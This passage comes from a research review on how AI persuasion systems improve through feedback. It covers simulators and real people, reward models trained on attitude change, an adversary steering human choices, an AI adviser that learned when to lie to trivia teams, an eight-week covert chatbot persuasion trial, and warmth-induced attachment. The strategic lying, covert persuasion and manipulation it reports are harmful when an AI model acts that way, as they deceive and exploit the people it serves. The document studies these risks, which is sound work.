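A quirk in the simulator therefore makes learning look faster than it is. In this case, the training curve showed a 20-point gain, but real users noticed no difference. Testing a persuader on a simulator it hasn't trained against, as some of the simulation studies did, catches only part of the problem. When Suh and colleagues paired the first assistant with the fine-tuned simulator, it still scored 12 points higher than the untrained version.

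One reason is that language models share quirks. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and agreed with one another considerably more than with the people.

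Some of these errors may not reflect flaws in the models, since a poster might have ignored a good reply because another had already convinced them. But replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave more weight to the writer's credibility and less to emotion than people did. A persuader trained on them would get little reward for discovering emotional tactics that work on people, so simulation can also miss learning that would happen with a real audience.

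### Yielding too easily or too uniformly

Simulated people tend to be too agreeable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers with the same 165 requests for a customer service agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users when it tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed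 the gap somewhat.

A simulated person who agrees too easily distorts the persuader's learning curve in two directions. The persuader starts with a higher score, so it reaches any threshold sooner than it would with real people. But if repeating a claim works about as well as arguing for it, better arguments earn almost no extra reward, so the persuader has less to learn and its curve looks flatter.

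A few words in the prompt can also change how often a simulated person yields. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to play the poster, it wrongly accepted an unpersuasive reply in 37.6% of all its judgements. When they asked it to predict the poster's reaction instead, wrong acceptances fell to 8.6%, but wrong rejections of persuasive replies rose from 8.0% to 38.2%.

When simulated people react too much alike, learning looks too fast, because a system can identify the better of two messages sooner. The difference Moore and colleagues found between the two groups would alone give real people's responses a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 700 people per message to detect a 3-point difference, by the standard sample-size formula. If a simulator's responses had a standard deviation of only 5 points, 44 conversations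 per message would be enough.

Training simulators on human data may not always make them more realistic. It helped in Suh and colleagues' study, but Zhou and colleagues found that four models trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, well below the best ordinary models. One of the four was trained on the same kind of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used. A simulator's realism on one task may not carry over to another.

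### Exact and immediate feedback

A simulated person can report its belief as a number after every message, at no cost. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* learned much faster with this kind of signal than from outcomes alone. Real people's beliefs are harder to measure because people round their answers, say what seems polite, or leave without reacting. Moore and colleagues got a rating after every message, but they paid their participants, and they warn that repeated questions may change how people respond.

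This also makes learning look faster than it would be with real people. If errors in people's reports vary as much as their real reactions do, the 700 people needed per message become 1,400. If, in addition, only one person in ten reveals any result, the system needs about 14,000 conversations per message, compared with 44 in the simulation. These figures are only illustrative, and a clever algorithm would need fewer conversations in both cases, but they show how much slower learning could be with real people.

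Delayed results also add waiting time. With a week's wait for each batch, 100 rounds of training would take almost two years.

### The case for simulation

The usual argument for simulation is that it is cheap and repeatable and harms nobody. Cost is a weaker reason than avoiding harm, because a single training run with real people would be fairly inexpensive. Moore and colleagues paid $2.50 per text conversation, so 3,840 conversations, enough for a substantial gain in one of the simulated studies, would cost $9,600 before fees. Comparing ten training methods three times each would cost about $288,000, which is a more serious obstacle. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study learned to make more than six false claims per case, but they deceived no one because the jurors were simulated.

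Simulation might also identify which methods work even if it gets the size of their effects wrong. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three published experiments on foreign policy decisions. One tested whether people took more risks when a choice was described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. For participants who decided alone, the simulation led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three experiments. For groups, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human effect in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people.

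Getting the direction of effects right is a sensible but modest standard. Coin flips would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the original experiments. Measuring learning also requires comparing persuaders that all work to some degree, so knowing the direction of an effect isn't enough.

Suh and colleagues provide better evidence that simulation can rank methods. Their simulator based on human data ranked five versions of the assistant in the same order as a benchmark built from real users' conversations, but the role-playing simulator rated the four trained versions almost equally. Moore and colleagues found that the ranking of persuaders changed with the choice of target, so a simulator's ranking should be trusted only if that simulator has already predicted how people rank some of the same systems.

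### Testing successive versions on people

A direct check would be to save copies of a persuader at several points during its training on simulated targets, then randomly assign real people to talk with one of them. If the copies' effects on people rose at the same points in training as their effects on the simulated targets, the simulation would be a good guide to how quickly the persuader learns to manipulate people. If the last copy influenced people no more than the first, the persuader would have learned only how to influence the simulator better.

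Nobody appears to have published such a test. El and Zou tried one of their trained models on people, which gives a single comparison with the untrained version. Moore and colleagues leave for future work whether persuaders that do well in simulation also do well with people.

The closest study is *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which tested one model on people after each of three training stages. The first stage used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model from refusing to write persuasive text. The second fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and the third trained it on argument pairs. Participants' average attitude change was 0.103 after the first stage, 0.178 after the second and 0.185 after the third, compared with 0.056 for a neutral text.

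These three points don't form a learning curve for one method, because each stage used a different kind of training, and the feedback came from earlier human ratings instead of a simulator. The apparent levelling off is also uncertain. With about 175 people per version, the results are consistent with a third-stage gain of up to about 0.06, which is about three quarters of the measured gain from the second stage.

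## Experiments in which systems learned from real people

Training a system on real people's reactions avoids the quirks of simulated targets, but the data take longer to collect and cost more. Only a few research groups have published such controlled experiments. Most ran a single round: they recorded people's reactions, used them to improve a system and then tested it on other people. In a few experiments, software changed the messages while responses were still arriving, so researchers can trace how the improvement built up.

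### A reward model trained on changes in attitude

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reported three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

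None of the models in the first experiment had special training in persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 conversations from that experiment, with ratings from before and after, to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model. They cut each conversation into shorter versions that ended after successive exchanges, and trained the model to predict from each version how far the participant's attitude would move by the end of the full conversation. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message, thumbs-up votes and ratings of the conversation, which made it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data.

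In the second experiment, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. (The third experiment used 20.)

Two open Llama models gained the most from the reward model. They moved attitudes by 7.3 points on average without it and by 2.3 points more with it, a rise of about a third. In a preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models moved attitudes by 9.8 points without the reward model and gained 0.6 points on average with it. They had no measurable gain in the second experiment and gained 0.8 points in the third. The elite debaters gained about one point from coaching on their own results.

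Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's candidate replies may be too alike for selection to make much difference. The reward model also had to choose among replies that followed a single strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The gain might have been larger than 2.3 points if it could have switched between strategies.

A much simpler kind of learning, testing several strategies and keeping the best, could have achieved about as much. The researchers randomly assigned eight strategies across the three experiments. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be persuasive. If the standard deviation is 15 points after adjusting for starting views, detecting that difference takes about 670 people per strategy by the standard formula, or about 5,400 for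 all eight. That is roughly a tenth of the number of conversations used for the reward model. A persuader's first few points of improvement may therefore need fairly little data, at least if someone has already thought of the right strategies.

Gains from different sources can also add up. Hackenburg and colleagues used part of their data to predict which combinations of model, strategy, training and personal information would work best, then checked the predictions on other conversations. The best combinations moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Part of this difference comes from using a better underlying model, so it doesn't measure how much one persuader can improve.

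Some participants in the later experiments had taken part in an earlier one. The three experiments had 42,357 different participants in total, and the first had 29,560. If those 29,560 were all different people, more than half of the 27,605 participants in the second experiment had also been in the first. This probably didn't inflate the gain much, because returning participants were as likely to get a Llama model without the reward model as one with it. Still, a strict test on held-out targets would have excluded them.

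The study also covers only one round of learning. The reward model in the third experiment was trained on the same 56,283 conversations, so it learned nothing from the second experiment. The study therefore measured only two points on the learning curve, one with no feedback and one after all of it. The Llama models gained an average of 0.04 points per thousand conversations, but most of the gain may have come from the first few thousand. The researchers could have checked this by training other reward models on 5,000 and 20,000 of the same conversations and testing them on people. In a continuous loop, the reward model would also have learned how people reacted to the replies it had chosen, which could have corrected some of its mistakes.

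### The cost in accuracy

The reward model chose replies only by their predicted effect on attitudes. The share of the Llama models' factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points when it was used. A language model with access to web search rated the claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

False claims don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. With the reward model, the Llama models made about one more claim per conversation. Across the three experiments, conditions with more claims were more persuasive, but having more false ones among them did not help. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy,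 but the result is consistent with accuracy having fallen as a side effect of making more claims. If so, a developer could also select for accuracy without losing much persuasive effect. In contrast, a penalty on misaligned strategies considerably slowed the progress of the courtroom models that Wei and colleagues trained.

The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate 9,270 conversations in which attitudes had moved further than expected. The share of the models' claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 points, but their persuasive effect rose by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

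In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, the fine-tuning that helped used arguments regardless of whether they had worked. Only the later training on argument pairs, which added almost nothing, used measured results. Across the two studies, researchers tried three ways of training on measured changes in attitude, and only the reward model clearly worked. It was trained on both successful and failed conversations, six times as many as the fine-tuned Llama models.

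### Learning people's habits of choice

An older study needed data from only a few hundred people per task. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an adversary, a program that steers people's choices towards a set goal. Training it directly on people would have taken too long, so they recorded people doing a task normally, trained a small neural network to predict their choices, and let the adversary practise on the network. Then they tested the adversary on new people.

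In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face and a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer one of them. In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible.

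The remaining task was a ten-round investment game. The person sent money to a partner, the amount tripled on the way, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary played the partner and tried to end up with as much money as it could.

| Task | People learned from | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's square 70% of the time (no preference would be 50%) |
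| Key presses | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order |
| Investment game | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

The adversary developed some recognisable tricks. With the squares, it rewarded its preferred square until the person had settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and notice. In the investment game, it repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. (Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to make both players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap in a test with 155 people.)

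The manipulation depended on data from people. In the squares task, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the imitation network to choose the target square only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an adversary trained against the network itself. The second adversary got real people to choose the target square 70% of the time, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

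The number of people is a poor measure of how much data the adversary had. The 770 people in the key-pressing task made almost 270,000 responses between them, whereas a fundraiser usually gets one result per conversation. The adversary also practised on the imitation network for at least 100,000 training steps, which required no additional people. A persuader could practise the same way, but predicting which of two squares someone will choose is much easier than predicting how they will respond to an argument.

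The study tested each adversary once, after training, so it has no learning curve. Dezfouli and colleagues described a loop in which researchers would retrain the network on people's responses to the adversary and repeat this until people behaved as intended. They expected the loop to work often, but they did not try it.

### An adviser that learned when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to advice. They gave 25 teams of three students an AI adviser for a 25-round trivia game. In each round, the students answered a question individually, saw the AI's answer and talked it over. They then divided points among themselves and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. The team's score was the number of points it had given to correct answers.

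For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time and did not try to mislead anyone. In the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score. A wrong answer could lower the score immediately, but it also reduced the team's trust in the AI, and so its influence in later rounds. The AI therefore needed to predict how trust would change. When it lied, it agreed with the team's most accurate member so far, if that person was wrong in that round.

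Twelve teams faced an attacker that used a cognitive model, which is a formula based on earlier research into trust. The formula treats trust as a random quantity:

$$t \sim \text{Beta}(1 + w_s n_s,\; 1 + w_f n_f)$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how much each right or wrong answer counts. Average trust is the first number in the brackets divided by the sum of both. If the weights are 1, an AI with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 9/12, or 75%. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or about 69%. The program estimated the weights after the tenth round, using data on people's trust during the honest rounds.

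The other 13 teams faced a data-driven attacker. It used a neural network that had learned from human play how teams divide their points depending on who had recently been right.

Teams scored significantly lower against the data-driven attacker than without an attack, and lower than the teams that faced the cognitive attacker. The drop under the cognitive attacker could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The neural network had also predicted more accurately how students divided their points, so better predictions of how people respond probably made the adviser more harmful.

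The evidence is thin because there were so few teams. The honest rounds always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Musaffar and colleagues compared the two attackers with each other and with the honest rounds, but not with an adviser that lied at random, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from the timing of the lies and how much from lying at all. The experiment also doesn't provide a learning curve, because it compared two finished designs and didn't test one design after different amounts of data.

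The students also learned, giving the AI's answers fewer and fewer points under the data-driven attack, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the AI had already done significant harm by then. The students had an unusual advantage, because the game revealed the right answer after every round. Someone who takes an AI's advice about a pension or a medical treatment may not find out for years, or ever, whether it was good.

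### Messages that improve as responses arrive

The charity experiment by Athey and colleagues comes much closer to a closed loop. The program updated its choices after each of ten batches of about 150 people, so the average response per batch, on a scale from −10 to 10, forms a real but noisy learning curve. The average stopped rising after the fourth batch, or about 620 people.

The program's average result during learning understated how well its final rule worked. Over all ten batches, the average response was 3.4, compared with an estimated 1.9 if the program had picked charities at random. When the researchers stopped the learning and tested the final rule on new people, it scored 5.7. Showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single charity, would have scored 4.7.

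Much of the gap between 3.4 and 5.7 probably comes from how the program had to experiment. Each of the eight charities always had a minimum chance of appearing:

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{-1/16}}{8}$$

Here $t$ is the number of people so far. The minimum shrinks so slowly that after 1,500 people it was still about 8% per charity. The seven less suitable charities together had at least a 55% chance of appearing, so even a program that knew the best charity for each person would have shown it less than half the time. The live results showed no improvement, although the program had learned a rule that would score more than two points higher once it stopped experimenting.

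The program could learn from so few people because the charities it chose among differed widely. Their average scores ranged from −1.0 to 4.7, and the researchers had deliberately included polarising ones. If the program had been choosing among eight slightly different appeals for the same charity, it would have needed far more people.

*Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) used a similar design to help people resist misleading messages. The researchers wanted to make people less willing to share false posts about COVID-19 without discouraging them from sharing true ones. They tested 40 combinations of measures on Facebook Messenger, with 7,498 people in Kenya and 7,794 in Nigeria. In the first stage, the program increasingly chose the combinations that had worked for earlier participants with similar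 characteristics. In the second, the researchers tested the best measures and a rule for targeting them.

In an early analysis, tips for spotting misinformation reduced the sharing of false posts by 7.5% compared with a control group, and reminders to think about accuracy reduced it by 4.5%. Warning labels made no difference. To measure how much the adaptation contributed, Offer-Westort and colleagues would have needed a second group of similar size in which the program didn't adapt. Because the first-stage responses arrived in sequence, someone with the data could plot a learning curve, though forced experimentation could flatten it, as it did in the charity study.

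*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) used a bandit algorithm to choose among types of message encouraging exercise, such as those that stressed its benefits or what people lose by skipping it. In one version of the system, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text. Participants rated how appropriate, relatable or useful each message was, and the algorithm learned from the ratings. The study also collected these ratings in conditions where no algorithm was learning, which could help to separate learning from boredom. If ratings fell in every condition but fell less where the algorithm was learning, the difference would be evidence of learning.

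The ratings are gameable feedback, though. The messages were meant to get people to walk more, but someone can rate a pleasant message highly without walking any more than before. A rising curve could therefore mean only that the program had learned what people like to read.

A later study, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), lasted 28 days, and every participant received messages from five systems in random order. One person gives too little feedback for an algorithm to learn much, so the bandit algorithms pooled results from all the participants. Switching between systems makes it harder to tell which one caused a change in a participant. If one system's message on Monday persuades someone to take up running, the motivation they report on Tuesday may be attributed to another system.

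These bandit algorithms choose among messages or types of message, but they don't retrain a language model. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planned five rounds of retraining a language model on human feedback, though not for persuasion. In each round, people watched videos of a robot called Pepper and compared the gestures it made while speaking. The researchers fine-tuned the model on this feedback, and it then produced the gestures for the next round. The robot's words stayed the same throughout, so they couldn't explain a change in people's ratings.

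No published experiment appears to have retrained a conversational persuader in this way, using people's changes in attitude as feedback. Such an experiment would not have to be impractically large. With a standard deviation of 15 points, about 3,500 conversations per round would usually be enough to detect a one-point improvement between rounds. Five rounds would take 17,500 conversations, less than a third as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

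## Studies that follow the same people for weeks

Most experiments so far have measured each person's response to a single conversation, but many people use the same chatbot every day. Repeated contact can strengthen or weaken a persuader's effect even if the persuader learns nothing. Several studies have followed the same people for days or weeks. Some of the chatbots in these studies kept notes on the user, but none changed its tactics based on earlier results.

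### Eight weeks of covert argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks using it for tasks such as planning trips. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week they held at least ten conversations on any subject.

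For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, for example in a chat about jobs or taxes. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of them to a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

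| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero and showed no clear growth. In seven weekly surveys, which asked one question about basic income, the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations. Each had a standard error of about 0.02, so the surveys could have missed a slow rise to 0.034, but they would have detected a rise to anything like the effect of one open conversation.

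### Why so little persuasion reached people

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the group ever saw the chatbot mention basic income, and it did so in about 3.4% of their conversations.

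The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the weak effect. People assigned to the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its side at least once. If the whole effect came from the people who heard it, they moved by an average of about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they moved no further. One likely reason is that the remarks were brief. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

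The effect may also have worn off between mentions. It was 0.122 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income on the day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within the previous seven days. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers ran it after seeing the main results and people chose when to talk about money. But the chatbot mentioned basic income an average of two or three times per person in eight weeks, so if the effect of each mention faded within days, little of it would have remained by the next one.

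Some people noticed what was happening. The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they still sent about as many messages as everyone else.

### What a fixed instruction leaves open

The hidden instruction stayed the same for all eight weeks, so the experiment gives a rough bound on covert influence that nobody has optimised for persuasion. It does not measure how fast such influence could improve.

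Before launch, Velez and colleagues optimised the instruction with a prompt-evolution program called GEPA. They scored each version on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised basic income, and how evenly it did so for the two sides. If they had scored the versions on changes in attitude instead, they would have built an adaptive persuader. With the first draft, the chatbot argued against basic income in only 2 of 40 test conversations. After two days of development, the chatbot instructed to oppose it raised the subject in 23 of 100.

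That persuader would probably have learned slowly. Based on the precision of the study's estimates and the standard sample-size formula, detecting an instruction twice as effective as the original would take about 2,800 people per version, each using the chatbot for eight weeks. With open conversations, a similar number of people would be enough to detect an improvement of a tenth, and the results would be available the same day. Learning how often to raise a subject is much faster, because a program can replay old messages and count mentions without waiting for anyone to change their mind.

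An operator who wants users to stay would also have a reason to keep the chatbot restrained. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and generated new replies under the open instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a reward model that predicts which replies users prefer, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training a system on both persuasion and user approval would therefore involve a trade-off, because the more forceful open approach persuades better but is likely to please people less.

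### A month with a warmer chatbot

Attachment to a chatbot may build more easily than agreement with its politics. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials with 3,534 British adults in total, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had only one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

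The researchers trained a *steering vector* to control the chatbot's warmth. The vector is a list of numbers that they added to the activity inside a Llama model as it wrote. Adding it made the model more personal, more humorous and more likely to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Each participant talked to a model set to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, about either emotional subjects or British policy.

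| Measure (0 to 100) | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 in the twentieth | Fell for warmer versions, rose for colder ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster for warmer versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster for warmer versions |
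| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher after the month | Measured only before and after |

About 23% of participants enjoyed the chatbot less as the month went on but felt sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, like the one psychologists have found in addiction. They estimate that the warmer versions caused this pattern in one additional person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

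The evidence for wanting is somewhat weaker than the evidence for liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may not have built up steadily. Participants' behaviour also provides some evidence, as 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had used the chatbot once. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

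The trial supports Gausen's view that influence accumulates, at least for attachment, but it did not test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. The closest measure was reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, and the warmer versions raised it by only 2.7 points.

The chatbot did not learn from its users' reactions, but the trial shows what a system could learn from them. Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. The trial compared five settings with about 400 people each, and an operator who wanted attached users could run the same comparison. Ratings from first conversations would also favour warmth, because it appeals most then, and would not reflect the later decline. Kirk and colleagues found a trend towards more warmth among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from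 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about +0.28.

### What a chatbot gains from knowing someone

To learn about one person, a system has to store information about them. *Tailored to you* reports on 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and no personal information for the rest.

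People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and became more inclined to take its advice. Memory made no significant difference to closeness. Since everyone used a chatbot, the study can't separate the effect of repeated contact from other things that changed over the five days, such as the assigned topics.

People did seem to reveal more when the chatbot had a memory. The number of personal details they shared per conversation grew by about 0.25 each day, compared with 0.16 when the chatbot had no personal information about them. At the end, participants listed unusual uses for a household object with the chatbot's help. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but no more impossible ones. The researchers had not planned either comparison as a main test, and they did not correct either one for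 the number of tests they ran.

Memory also had little effect in the month-long trial, even though participants clearly noticed it. But in both studies it mainly stored what people had said about themselves and what the chatbot had advised. A record of which approaches had worked might be more useful, but a month of weekday conversations gives only 20 results, about as many as each debater in the coaching experiment had. That is too few to show which of two similar tactics works better. The stored personal details could help sooner, by letting a system match one person with others it has already learned from.

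### Targets who grow wary

People can also learn about the persuader. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Before answering each question, most of them chatted with a partner, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on a random selection of questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. Human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

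Overall, 67.5% of people's choices matched the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human partners. The human partners' success rate did not change across questions, but Claude's started about 13 points higher and fell by about one point with each question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the same human level and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by the end.

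Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, on which its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, the fall was under half a point and could have been chance. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer while people remained at least 80% confident in the right one, their rate of agreement with it dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. After the same experience with a human partner, the rate barely changed.

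It isn't clear why people were less forgiving of AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI's messages may have been easier to recognise as persuasion. In their analysis, another language model counted about 5.3 repeated rhetorical patterns per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for human partners.

Because of this kind of resistance, it makes sense for a system that interacts with the same person repeatedly to lie rarely, and only when it matters. The trivia adviser built by Musaffar and colleagues did this. A fraudster who contacts each target once has no such reason to hold back, unless the targets warn one another.

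Resistance may appear within a single conversation too. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people debate GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. Changes of position became rarer as the debate went on. But GPT-4o's position shifted more than the participants' did, moving an average of 1.2 points towards theirs on a five-point scale, although the researchers had told it to disagree. A persuader's effect can therefore level off because the persuader's own position has moved towards the other person's.

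Two other studies could help show whether wariness grows over weeks, but each has a gap. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published conversations from 770 Italians who each debated the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments. Carrillo and colleagues don't analyse how these ratings changed over time, and they had no control group. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. If people who disliked the model's arguments were more likely to leave, the model would seem to grow more persuasive even if it didn't.

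*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study of 1,400 Americans. The researchers assigned people to 12 sessions with a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so comparing it with the others can show the total change over the three weeks but not when it happened.

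### How long the effects last

Influence can build up only if some of it lasts until the next interaction. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Velez and colleagues followed the decline more closely in a pilot study on the same platform. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that it was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks, 0.06 after eight weeks, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, and the last figure could have been due to chance. The effect on one belief lasted longer than most, and after eight weeks people who had heard the one-sided version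 were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

These figures measure what remains after one conversation or a short campaign. Repetition might make a change in attitude last longer, but Velez and colleagues don't know whether it did. They had planned another survey four weeks after the covert campaign but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

### How changes in the target bend the curve

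Suppose that a fixed persuader talks to one person every month, and that 40% of its effect survives from one month to the next, roughly as in the GPT-4o follow-up. The total effect after conversation $k$ is

$$E_k = 0.4\,E_{k-1} + a_k$$

where $a_k$ is what the new conversation adds. If the target stays equally receptive, each conversation adds 10 points. If the target grows wary, each might add a fifth less than the one before.

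| Conversation | Total effect, receptive target | Total effect, increasingly wary target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 7.9 |

The total rises quickly and then levels off when the target is receptive, which looks like a learning curve even though the persuader has learned nothing. If the target is wary, the total peaks at the second conversation and then falls.

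If the wary person instead meets an adaptive persuader that becomes a quarter more effective after every conversation, its improvement exactly cancels the person's growing wariness. Each conversation then adds 10 points, and the totals match those of the fixed persuader with a receptive target. Researchers could not tell the two cases apart by following these people, however long the study lasted. In the fifth month, the fixed persuader would still have an effect of 10 points on someone new, while the adaptive one would have an effect of about 24 if what it had learned applied to other people.

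Habituation also gives a system fewer results to learn from. People who find a chatbot less engaging may talk to it less or stop, and those who remain may be the ones it influences most easily. The system's average effect would then rise even if its effect on each remaining person stayed the same.

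## Commercial and malicious use of feedback from audiences

A company with a large audience can learn from new people every day instead of waiting weeks for the same people to come back. Each person leaves a record of what they clicked on, answered or ignored. Meta and the app company Chai Research have both published tests of systems that learned from such records. Scammers and propagandists keep similar records, but there is much less evidence that they have learned from them.

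### An ad writer trained on clicks

When a business creates an ad for Facebook, a tool called Text Generation suggests new versions of the ad's text. The business can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery software favours the ones that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used past clicks to train AdLlama, a new model for this tool.

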